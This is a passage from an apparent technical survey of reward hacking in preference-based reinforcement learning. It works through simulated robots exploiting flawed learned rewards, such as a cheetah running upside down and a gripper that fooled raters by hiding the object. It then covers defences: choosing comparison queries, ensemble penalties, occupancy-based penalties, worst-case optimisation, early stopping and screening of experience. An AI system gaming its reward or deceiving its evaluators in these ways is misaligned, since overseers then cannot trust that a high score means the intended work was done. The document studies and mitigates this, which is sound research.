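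Correcting the exploit requires comparing a clip of the cheetah running upside down with a clip of it running upright. If a share $p$ of the clips shows the exploit and the program pairs clips at random, the chance of such a pair is $2p(1-p)$. This is 50% when half the clips show the exploit, but only 2% when 1% or 99% of them do. At 99%, nearly every comparison is between two inverted runs. A penalty for being upside down would lower both clips' summed rewards equally and cancel out, so the answers train the model to rank inverted runs but not to score upright running higher. At either 1% or 99%, 50 comparisons have a 63% chance of including at least one useful pair.

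Ibarz and colleagues argued that drops in the Atari scores were temporary because the exploit soon filled the agent's clips. By this arithmetic, having more clips of the exploit helps only while other clips still show different behaviour to compare it with.

Timing also matters, because the rate of comparisons in the 2017 experiments fell during training. Suppose the rate was proportional to $1/(1+t/2)$, with $t$ in millions of steps, and training lasted 20 million steps. Of the 525 comparisons left after the untrained policy's share, about 152 would then come from the first two million steps and about 21 from the last two million. If an exploit appeared in 1% of the clips during those last two million steps, the chance that any comparison paired it with the intended gait would be only about one in three.

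The 2017 allowance for careless raters could also slow a correction, because a surprising answer can then count as a mistake. When the model scores the exploit 2 points higher over a clip, a rejection changes the network about two-thirds as strongly as it would without the allowance. At a gap of 5 points, the change is about a tenth as strong, and at 15 points, the gap in the cheetah example, there is almost no change. The most overrated movements are therefore the hardest to correct by small adjustments, although fitting a new network from scratch could still make use of the rejections. This effect follows from the formula, but no one has reported it in practice.

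### What a rater can notice

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) includes a small test of how well people can judge success from video. Two of the researchers rated recordings of policies trained on reward functions that language models had written as code. Their ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on a set of robot-arm tasks, 0.57 on standard MuJoCo tasks and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid tasks. The raters agreed well with each other (0.83), so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low correlations. The researchers suggest that forward speed is hard to judge when the gait is poor.

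Part of the mismatch arises because the benchmark's hand-written reward can be high for unnatural movement. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned over 75% of that reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these earned about as much.

People watching a video can miss excessive force because, like a walking robot's torques, it is hard to see. One policy for a robot arm that scratches a patient's itch scored well on its benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

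If the exploit itself fools the rater, as with the gripper that hid the object behind its hand, more comparisons only strengthen it.

### Which pairs to show

A training program limited to a few hundred comparisons can pick pairs of clips at random or pick the pairs on which several reward models disagree most, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) did. *PEBBLE* (2021) added a third option, entropy sampling, which picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50/50.

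Suppose three reward models each predict the chance that the rater will prefer the first clip of a pair. The last column gives the entropy of their average prediction, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for certainty.

| Pair of clips | Three predictions | Spread (standard deviation) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar upright runs | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A crawl and a roll | 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
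| A good run and a fall | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| An overrated inverted run and an upright run | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Disagreement sampling picks the crawl and the roll. Entropy sampling ranks that pair equally with the two similar runs, where the answer would improve the models little. Both methods skip the last pair, even though its answer would correct the exploit, because the models' wrong prediction for it is as confident as their prediction for the good run and the fall. Random selection wastes questions on obvious pairs, but it can still pick the last pair because it doesn't depend on the models' confidence.

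The experiments show no clearly best way to choose comparisons. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that disagreement sampling made performance worse on some tasks. The researchers call this method a crude approximation and would rather choose each comparison by how much its answer is expected to help. *PEBBLE* found that disagreement and entropy sampling both beat random selection on Quadruped, a four-legged body, but not on the simpler Walker and Cheetah. Both studies measured true return, so neither shows which method catches exploits.

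### Wider experience before the first question

An untrained policy mostly twitches, and a rater learns little from comparing two twitches. *PEBBLE* therefore lets the policy explore for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a question. During this stage the reward has nothing to do with the task. The policy earns more for reaching states unlike those already in its memory:

$$r^{\text{explore}}(s_t) = \lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \rVert$$

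Here $s_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the current state $s_t$ among the stored states. The program divides the distance between them by a running estimate of its standard deviation to keep the scale steady. A cheetah that has only lain on its front gets a large reward when it first rolls over, and smaller rewards as similar states are added to the store. The first comparisons can then cover more varied movement, possibly including some that would otherwise appear only later, as exploits.

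After that, the program alternates between collecting comparisons and training the policy. About every 20,000 steps, or roughly 20 episodes, it collects a batch of comparisons between 50-step clips and then refits three reward models.

*PEBBLE* trains the policy with soft actor-critic, which reuses stored experience and so needs fewer simulated steps than the 2017 algorithm. However, the stored rewards become outdated whenever the reward model changes. Suppose the memory holds thousands of inverted cheetah steps with a learned reward of 6, and the updated model would give them 1. If the old rewards stayed in memory, they would keep training the policy to lie on its back. *PEBBLE* therefore recalculates the reward of every stored step after each refit, so a correction applies to past experience as well as new behaviour.

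*PEBBLE* tested its method on Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped from the DeepMind Control Suite, using a scripted teacher that answered 400, 700 or 1,400 comparisons. The results are averages over ten runs. With 1,400 comparisons, the method reached the same true return as soft actor-critic trained directly on the true reward. The paper also reimplemented the 2017 method with PPO, a newer algorithm than the original one, and gave it 1,400 or 2,100 comparisons. This version did not match PPO trained on the true reward. Each method was compared with its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, so soft actor-critic's advantage over PPO can't alone explain the difference.

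On Quadruped, recalculating the stored rewards improved performance significantly, and exploring first improved it further. Exploring first also helped the rebuilt 2017 method on Quadruped and Walker, so its benefit does not depend on the rest of *PEBBLE*.

A policy that earns the same true return as one trained on the true reward is unlikely to be exploiting the learned reward in widespread, harmful ways. But the scripted teacher judged Walker by the same formula used to compute the true return, and that formula gives full reward for walking on one leg, so a policy could match the true return with that gait. Only the separate demonstration with human trainers corrected the gait.

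In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) recorded 50,000 steps of a random policy, labelled every step with the lowest possible reward, and trained the reward model on these labels before the first comparison. They also added the recordings to the policy's replay buffer and trained the policy briefly, so that people would not use their first comparisons on the poor movements already recorded.

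Adding this stage to *PEBBLE* and three related methods on nine tasks, including Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 method-task combinations and never significantly hurt either. Chance alone would produce only a few such improvements. The tests with the scripted teacher measured true return or task success, not exploitation. Random recordings train the reward model to give twitching a low reward, but they are unlikely to include a coordinated exploit such as running fast on the back.

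### Asking about imagined behaviour

In all these methods, the body has to perform an exploit before a rater can reject it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed ReQueST, which shows people imagined behaviour instead. A network first learns from recordings, random ones in these experiments, how actions change the state. The program then uses this model to construct a trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

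$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how useful the trajectory would be as a question, $p(\tau)$ is its probability under the learned model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be. Each round uses four versions of $J$. One favours disagreement among the reward models, one favours high predicted reward, one favours low predicted reward, and one favours novelty.

The high-reward version targets reward hacking by showing the user the behaviour that the reward model currently rates highest. If the model overrated the inverted cheetah, the user would see that gait before any policy had learned it, provided that the network had learned how the cheetah moves on its back. Disagreement and entropy sampling miss exploits that the reward models are confident about, but that confidence helps the high-reward version expose them.

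The user also answers differently, labelling each step good, neutral or unsafe, so rejecting an exploit doesn't require a second clip. The user can keep answering until the imagined best behaviour looks right, and only then let a planner act on the learned reward.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users on handwritten digits, a point moving around a flat map, and a car-racing video game, none of which involves a walking body. They measured susceptibility to reward hacking only on the map, as the share of neutral or unsafe states that the reward model labelled good. This share became very small with ReQueST. Reward models trained only on behaviour from the training environment learned that continuing past the goal was good. Agents trained on those models failed in 75% of test runs, while ReQueST's agent never entered the trap on the map.

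The map was a favourable test because the researchers deliberately started training in the corner opposite the trap, so ordinary behaviour rarely came near it. They also measured the error rate on expert and random recordings, which would miss a false reward in places that neither covers.

The best amount of realism depended on the task. On the map, ReQueST needed to generate states that the point could not reach from its starting position. In the racing game, it did best when every generated sequence followed the learned dynamics model. For a Hopper, too little realism could fill the queries with impossible jumps, while too much could exclude the strange gait that a long training run would eventually find.

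### Comparing the policy with a trusted one

When an exploit has taken over, a trusted policy can provide different behavior for raters to compare it with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a hand-written proxy reward and learns a correction $g$ to add to it at every step. In each round, a policy trains on the corrected reward, and a rater compares its episodes with those of a reference policy. Even if the trained policy now runs only on its back, the rater can still compare that gait with the reference policy's.

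Suppose the proxy is forward speed. The inverted cheetah earns 6,000 points and the upright reference 4,000, but the rater prefers the reference. The correction could take more than 2,000 points from the inverted run or add them to the upright one, and either would fit the answer. The method encourages the first choice by minimising

$$\text{preference loss} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big].$$

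Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over an episode. "Agree" refers to pairs that the original proxy ranked as the rater did, and "disagree" refers to the rest. The second term penalises corrections to the "agree" pairs, where the proxy was already right. The third penalises corrections to the preferred episode in each "disagree" pair, so most of the correction falls on the behaviour the rater rejected. Both penalties fade over the rounds, in case the proxy's mistake was to undervalue good behaviour.

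The researchers used four tasks with proxies already known to cause reward hacking: pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, the merging cars described earlier, and a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. None involves locomotion, and all the preferences were simulated. The results are averages over three runs. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference in all four tasks. In every task except the merging cars, the method also significantly beat each competing method in at least one round.

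One competing method also learned a correction, but it drew its comparison pairs only from the policy trained on the current reward. It performed poorly even with many comparisons, and adding the loss above did not make it as efficient as the proposed method, except in traffic. This supports the argument that correcting an exploit requires comparing it with different behaviour. Even with a randomly initialised reference policy, the proposed method matched or beat its competitors.

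These experiments test exploitation more directly than the studies of walking robots, because each starting reward had a known exploit and the researchers tracked the true return as they repaired the reward. When they kept training policies on the finished reward, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually fell in the insulin task. The insulin repair withstood little more optimisation than was used while comparisons were being collected.

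Under the accompanying theorem, a policy that has stopped changing between rounds does at least as well as the reference policy if the rater makes no mistakes, judges whole episodes by regret and compares all the relevant pairs. This is a low standard when the cheetah keeps falling over under the reference policy.

### Comparing groups of clips

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that lets raters choose which groups of movements to compare. The program sorts recorded movements into nested groups by similarity and displays them on a circular chart. The rater selects two groups, watches their clips, moves any that seem out of place, and chooses the better group. If one group has eight clips and the other five, a single answer produces eight pairs for training the reward model. Using every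 possible pair, which would be 40 in this example, often left policies stuck with poor behaviour.

The program also suggests groups, favouring those of similar size where the reward models disagree a lot about comparisons between groups but little about comparisons within them. The user can ignore the suggestions, which matters for exploits that all the models overrate. A user who notices a cluster of inverted cheetahs could compare the whole cluster with upright runs.

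The researchers simulated three kinds of user. One compared the pairs suggested by the program, one compared suggested groups, and one chose groups freely. Each gave 400 answers per run, and the table shows the average and standard deviation of the true return over five runs.

| Body | Suggested pairs | Suggested groups | Freely chosen groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,221 ± 471 | 1,754 ± 851 | 2,053 ± 443 |
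| HalfCheetah | 579 ± 195 | 1,372 ± 799 | 1,269 ± 1,583 |
| Walker | 92 ± 155 | 118 ± 268 | 603 ± 642 |

The comparison favors the group methods because they got more training pairs from the same number of answers. Across six tasks, suggested pairs produced an average of 400 training pairs, freely chosen groups 690 and suggested groups 1,209. With equal numbers of training pairs, suggested groups did worse than suggested pairs. Freely chosen groups still did best on average, but their lead over suggested pairs was not statistically significant. The simulated user also chose groups by their true returns, which a real person could only estimate.

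The average true return on Walker fell after two to three million steps. Kompatscher and colleagues attribute this to harder tasks sometimes going unsolved, but that would explain a low return better than a falling one. Either reward exploitation or unstable training could cause such a fall, and the curves can't distinguish between them because they show only the true return.

Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning then used both tools to train Hopper, spending 21 minutes with each. With the group tool they produced 86.7% more preferences, and 10.8% of these contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The average return was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but the researchers do not claim that the difference is statistically significant. A Hopper that stands still earns nearly 1,043 under the standard formula, so that average alone does not show that the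 Hopper learned to hop. But the group tool gave the better policy in seven of the ten sessions, and in those seven the Hopper did learn to move forward. Neither study measured how much the policies exploited the learned reward.

### Asking about one quality at a time

A gait can be fast but unstable, and a single overall choice doesn't show how the judge weighed speed against stability. *MAPL* (2026) asks a language model separate questions about how well a robot follows the commanded speed, how stable it is and how smoothly it moves. The language model receives a sample of the recorded states as numbers rather than video. It answers each question several times, and the program keeps the majority answer.

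A network then learns a separate score for each quality, and the reward combines them. On flat ground, speed has a weight of 1.5, stability 1.0 and smoothness 0.1. The weight for smoothness rises to 0.25 on stairs and obstacles. During training, the program refits the scores once for every 100 policy updates.

The researchers checked the language model's answers on 100 pairs of recordings against the matching parts of a hand-written expert reward.

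| Questions put to the language model | Overall | Speed | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall question | 63% | | | |
| One prompt asking for three judgments | | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Separate prompts, each asked several times | | 88% | 76% | 98% |

Asking separate, repeated questions clearly improved judgments of speed. The gain for stability was so small that it could be due to chance. Smoothness was easy to judge either way.

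*MAPL* rewards the policy for changes in the combined score $F$, not for the score itself. This looks like protection against a robot that holds an overrated pose, because the reward stops once the score stops rising. Discounting removes that protection. For an episode without end and a discount factor $\gamma$, the return is

$$\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^t\big(F(s_t)-F(s_{t-1})\big) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^tF(s_t) - \gamma F(s_0).$$

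The last term depends only on where the robot starts, so the best policy is the same as if the score itself were the reward, and it still gains just as much from an overrated pose. In the experiments, rewarding changes in the score made training faster and the final policies better, but the formula gives no reason to expect less reward hacking.

The tests used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in the Isaac Gym simulator instead of MuJoCo. They measured speed tracking and did not compare learned with true return during training. The researchers also recorded body height, roll and pitch on flat ground, at 20 random steps in each of 16 environments. Robots trained with *MAPL* stayed closer to the desired upright posture than those trained with the expert reward. These posture measurements rule out some ugly gaits that a speed score would miss, such as running with a heavy lean, but they can't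 show whether the robot uses all four legs properly.

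## Can the training algorithm avoid exploiting a flawed reward?

Human raters eventually stop comparing clips, and many hand-written rewards never had a rater to correct them. Without raters, any protection has to come from the training algorithm, which needs a sign that a high score is false. Researchers have used disagreement among reward models, distance from a trusted policy and slowing progress on the proxy reward for this. Another method screens each new experience by its likely effect on later training. Of the methods described below, only this screening method has results for Ant and HalfCheetah.

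### Penalising disagreement

Christiano and colleagues trained their policies on the average of three reward models. An average can be high because all three scores are high or because one is very high. Suppose the models score two gaits as follows.

| Gait | Three scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward lunge | 6, 2, 1 | 3.0 | 2.16 | 0.84 |
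| Steady hop | 2.5, 2.4, 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 2.42 |

Training on the mean score favours the lunge, but only because of a single model's score. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean reverses the order, and even a quarter of a standard deviation would be enough here.

The penalty can also discourage good gaits, because the scores 6, 2 and 1 could belong to an excellent gait that only the first model scored correctly. The models' scores differ most on movements that are rare in their training clips, and a better way of running is rare in those clips until a policy discovers it.

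The penalty fails when all the models make the same mistake. Suppose every training clip shows an upright cheetah. Resampling gives each model a different selection of clips, but none shows an inverted cheetah. The models might then score the inverted gait 6.0, 6.1 and 5.9, and the upright one 5.0, 5.1 and 4.9. Both standard deviations are 0.08, so the inverted gait still scores one point higher after the penalty. The penalty also fails when the raters are fooled. Ten models trained on the clips of the gripper that hid the object would probably agree that the gripper was holding the object.

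### Judging a policy by its worst plausible return

A small ensemble contains only a few guesses about the reward. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) proposed drawing a very large number of guesses. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) developed the method and tested it on Atari games, with rewards learned from comparisons.

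The program starts from 12 ranked recordings of play, which give 66 pairs. A network learns to compress each screen into 64 numbers, written $\phi(s)$, and is then frozen. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, $w \cdot \phi(s)$. A random search tries many sets of weights and keeps them in proportion to how well they fit the rankings under the Bradley-Terry formula. Because the network is frozen, the program only has to add up the numbers for each recording once, and a laptop can draw 100,000 sets of weights in about five minutes. An older method had to train a policy for each set of weights it tried, which took over ten hours each time.

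To judge a policy $\pi$, the program adds up the 64 numbers over its episodes and averages the totals, which gives $\Phi_\pi$. The policy's return under the $i$-th set of weights is then

$$J_i(\pi) = w_i \cdot \Phi_\pi.$$

The 5th percentile of these returns is a cautious estimate, since 95% of the sampled rewards give a higher return. The researchers compared partly trained policies with one that did nothing, which they included to see whether it would exploit the learned reward.

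| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, weakest partly trained policy | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the cautious estimate reveals the exploit. The idle policy survived for 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out, so a mean reward of only 0.001 per step was enough to rank it first. Under other plausible weights, each step has a slightly negative reward, which adds up to a very large loss over that many steps. MuJoCo episodes last at most 1,000 steps, which limits how far small gains or losses per step can add up.

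In Breakout, the same 5th-percentile estimate ranked doing nothing above both the weakest policy and the best one. The best recording scored only 32 points, so the rankings contained no evidence about play as good as the best policy's, which scored 401. Brown and colleagues then added one recording of the best policy and one of the idle policy to the rankings. The 5th percentile rose to 289.1 for the best policy and fell to −13.5 for the idle one. The extra feedback corrected the error, and the uncertainty estimate was useful mainly for showing where more feedback was needed.

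All the sampled rewards also depend on the same 64 numbers. If a network of this kind discarded information about which of a robot's feet touches the ground, none of the samples could reward using both legs.

More recently, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained a language model against an ensemble of reward models and found only a limited improvement over the starting policy. Their own method, described below, had a better worst-case return. This is weak evidence about locomotion, because the ensemble was a baseline in that experiment and text has little in common with gaits.

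### Staying close to a trusted policy

An algorithm can also distrust unfamiliar behaviour directly, without asking whether reward models disagree about it. *Correlated Proxies* derives such a method from its definition of reward hacking. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. As before, $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, but later steps now count for less. Researchers call this distribution the policy's occupancy measure. The method maximises

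$$\hat J(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi)}, \qquad \chi^2(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\left(\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right),$$

where $\hat J$ is the average proxy reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The ratio in the brackets is large wherever the new policy spends much more time than the reference policy does.

Language-model training usually measures distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which averages the logarithm of this ratio. The difference matters for rare behaviour. Suppose a new cheetah policy spends half its time upside down and the other half running as the reference policy does when upright.

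| Share of time the reference policy spends upside down | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 15.8 | 2.8 |
| never | infinite | infinite |

Language-model training also usually compares only the actions that the two policies choose in the same state. For a robot, a small difference in actions can have large effects. A hard push lasting a few steps may turn the cheetah over. Even if the new policy then applies the same torques as the reference policy would in that position, the cheetah spends the rest of the episode in states that the reference policy never reaches. *Correlated Proxies* gives a similar example from a simulator of diabetes patients, where a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy pushed glucose far outside the healthy range.

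The algorithm can't list the occupancy of every state because the body's positions are continuous. Instead, it trains another network, a discriminator, to tell the new policy's steps from the reference policy's. It uses the discriminator's output to estimate the ratio of the two policies' occupancies, and lowers the reward for steps that look unlike the reference policy's.

The method comes with a guarantee. Shift and rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's behaviour. Let $a$ be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, and let $c = \sqrt{\chi^2}$. Then

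$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{a - c\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho}.$$

The proxy equals $\rho$ times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The remainder has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. A policy at distance $c$ can raise the remainder's average by at most $c\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so at most that much of the proxy gain can be false.

For example, with a correlation of 0.8, the square root is $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$. If a policy gains 1 on the proxy at a distance of 1.2, at most $0.6 \times 1.2 = 0.72$ of that gain can come from the remainder, so the true gain is at least $0.28/0.8 = 0.35$. At a distance of 2, the remainder could contribute as much as 1.2, and the true reward might fall by 0.25 despite the same proxy gain.

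The guarantee holds only if the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does. The inverted cheetah breaks this condition when the reference policy always runs upright. On upright running, the proxy correlates perfectly with the true reward, so the theory's suggested weight, $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the proxy and $\rho$ is the correlation, is zero. Using this weight without checking the condition would remove the penalty even though the proxy wrongly rewards behavior that the reference policy never shows.

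In the experiments, the researchers instead tried a range of weights and reported the best one for each task. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, all with the $\chi^2$ penalty. The proxies were hand-written except in the chatbot task, where the proxy was a small reward model and the true reward was a larger one.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
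|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | not tested |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the reference policy. The occupancy penalty prevented this in all four tasks where it differs from the action penalty. It closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The researchers needed the true reward to choose the penalty's best weight, so a designer who doesn't have the true reward could do worse.

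### When no penalty is right

A penalty for leaving the reference policy also discourages real improvements. Suppose a simulated cheetah's reference policy is a slow walk, and the learned reward overrates running upside down. The penalty discourages running upside down, but it also discourages a fast upright run, because both differ from the slow walk.

| Gait | Learned return | Distance from the reference policy |
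|---|---|---|
| Slow walk (reference) | 1,000 | 0 |
| Upright run | 5,000 | 8 |
| Inverted run | 6,000 | 9 |

The upright run beats the walk only if $\lambda$ is below $4{,}000/8 = 500$, and it beats the inverted run only if $\lambda$ is above $1{,}000/1 = 1{,}000$, so no value of $\lambda$ makes it beat both. If the inverted run were at a distance of 12, any value between 250 and 500 would work. The penalty can therefore select the good gait only if the exploit is far enough beyond it. This is less likely with a weak reference policy, because a good run is then also far from that policy.

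In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, the researchers looked for a suitable $\lambda$ in four gridworlds. In each of ten runs, they compared a safe reference policy, a policy that exploited the flawed reward and a policy trained on the true reward. In Rocks and Diamonds, no value of $\lambda$ ranked the true-reward policy first in any run. In tomato watering, a suitable value existed in at most 30% of runs, depending on the type of penalty and how the researchers added randomness to the policies.

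The gridworld check ranked three existing policies and trained none with the occupancy penalty, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the tomato result in *Correlated Proxies*, where the penalty raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17. Training can find a policy outside those three, and that policy may earn plenty of true reward without being the best possible. The two experiments also took their reference policies from different sources, and the penalty depends heavily on which reference policy is used.

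Staying near a policy's actions also does not always prevent exploitation. Bakshi and Bose's planner stayed near them, but hard search still exploited the learned reward on HalfCheetah.

### Preparing for the worst reward

The occupancy penalty assumes one particular proxy and adds caution to it. Liu and colleagues instead consider every possible true reward that has the stated correlation with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With both rewards rescaled as before, the worst case for a given policy has an exact formula:

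$$\text{worst true gain} = \rho\,a - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{c^2 - a^2}.$$

With the new formula, the policy at distance 1.2 in the earlier example has a worst-case gain of 0.40 instead of 0.35, and a policy at distance 2 has a worst-case loss of 0.24 instead of 0.25. Both formulas are positive exactly when $a > c\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so for a policy that already exists, the new formula never guarantees an improvement that the old one doesn't. Training with the new formula can still produce a different policy, because it maximises a different quantity.

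Liu and colleagues tested the method on the same five kinds of task, with five runs each. It achieved better worst-case returns than the occupancy penalty, and its true returns were competitive. The worst-case comparison favours the new method because it maximises worst-case return. To set the correlation, the researchers tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Unlike the choice of weight in *Correlated Proxies*, this selection doesn't require the true reward, but it cannot confirm that the chosen correlation is correct.

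A variant of the method assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and acceleration. A designer can then use the worst-case weights to see which features a policy neglects. For HalfCheetah, the features might include speed, torso angle and effort. The variant lost some of its advantage when the researchers evaluated it with features missing from the proxy. If the designer left out torso angle, the worst case would not cover an upside-down run.

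The most practical finding is that the occupancy penalty's discriminator needs enough training. In the original version, it received so few updates that it underestimated how unusual some behaviour was, and policies still reached states that the reference policy had never visited. Training it more thoroughly made such visits much rarer in some tasks and improved the worst-case return, even with the rest of the method unchanged. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator flagged no unfamiliar states, but the researchers suspect it may have missed rare ones.

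### Stopping before the true reward falls

A designer could also train on the flawed reward as usual and stop before the policy starts to exploit it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) shows when to stop in environments with finitely many states and actions.

Their argument is geometric. A policy's occupancy can be written as a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair. The policy's return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for its pair. A reward therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, and a policy's return grows as its list moves in that direction. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward, ignoring differences that cannot affect any comparison between policies. If $\theta$ is less than 90°, moving straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true return.

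The list of how much time the policy spends on each behaviour cannot move in a straight line forever, because no entry can fall below zero. Once a cheetah has stopped standing still altogether, training cannot raise its reward by reducing that time further. The list has then reached a boundary and has to move along it, at some angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's, the list could now be moving at an angle as large as $\varphi + \theta$ to the true reward's direction. If that angle exceeds 90°, the true return falls.

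Suppose that $\theta$ is at most 30°. Sliding along a boundary at 45° to the proxy's direction is safe, because the total cannot exceed 75°. A later boundary at 70° could bring the total to 100°, so training should stop there. The algorithm can detect this without knowing the true reward, because the proxy return rises more slowly as $\varphi$ grows. The rule is to stop as soon as

$$\frac{\hat J(\pi_{i+1}) - \hat J(\pi_i)}{\lVert d_{i+1} - d_i\rVert} < \sin\theta\,\lVert \hat r\rVert,$$

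where $d_i$ is the list for the $i$-th policy. The left side measures how much proxy return the policy gains for each unit of change in its behaviour. With $\theta = 30°$ and a proxy of length 1, the threshold is 0.5. The gain is 0.71 at 45° and 0.34 at 70°.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on gridworlds, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states, for a total of 30,400 combinations of environment and proxy. They generated the true rewards at random and made each proxy by mixing the true reward with another random reward. Without early stopping, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but it reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

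The rule depends on a reliable upper limit for $\theta$. If the real angle exceeds that limit, the true return can fall as far as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from occasional expert judgements. If the data show only upright cheetahs, the estimate could be far too low. The method would also have to approximate occupancies for a MuJoCo body, and measuring small changes in them would be slow and noisy.

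Bakshi and Bose's HalfCheetah results suggest that a useful stopping point can exist for a reward learned from people. But the researchers found it using the true reward, which a designer relying on comparisons would not have.

### Screening each new experience

Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) examines individual steps of experience before the policy learns from them. Each step records a state, the torques, the reward and the next state. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests the method on four gridworlds and three MuJoCo bodies (Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah). The experimenters planted all the reward flaws.

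MCVL needs some initial experience that contains no exploit. In the MuJoCo environments, a random policy collects this experience, taking 30,000 steps in Reacher and 100,000 in each of the others. A reward model learns to predict the rewards in these data, and a value network learns to estimate future return. Because the environment supplies the rewards, MCVL uses no human comparisons at any stage.

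After this, the program compares the reward of every new step with the reward model's prediction. If they nearly agree, it stores the step as usual. For Ant and HalfCheetah, a difference of 2 points or more triggers a closer check. The program makes two copies of the learner and trains each for 10,000 updates. One copy sees the suspicious step in every batch, while the other never sees it. Both resulting policies then control the simulated body from the same starting positions, and the program scores each episode by

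$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n\,\hat Q(s_n,a_n),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model, $\hat Q$ is the value network and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the copy trained on the suspicious step scores at least as high as the other, the program stores the step, and both networks can learn from it. Otherwise it discards the step and restarts the episode.

Suppose a HalfCheetah dips its front tip while running at speed 7 and receives about 240 points instead of 7. The copy that learns from this step starts to run in a crouch. The reward model has not learned the false bonus for crouching, so it scores the crouched run mainly by speed, and the program rejects the step if crouching slows the body down. If crouching did not slow it down, the step could pass, and the reward model would then start to learn the bonus.

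The long forecast is necessary because one update barely changes the policy. By the time the policy's behaviour has shifted, the reward model and the value network have already learned to assign high value to the exploit. In a gridworld test, the researchers compared policies before and after a single update and could not reliably prevent hacking.

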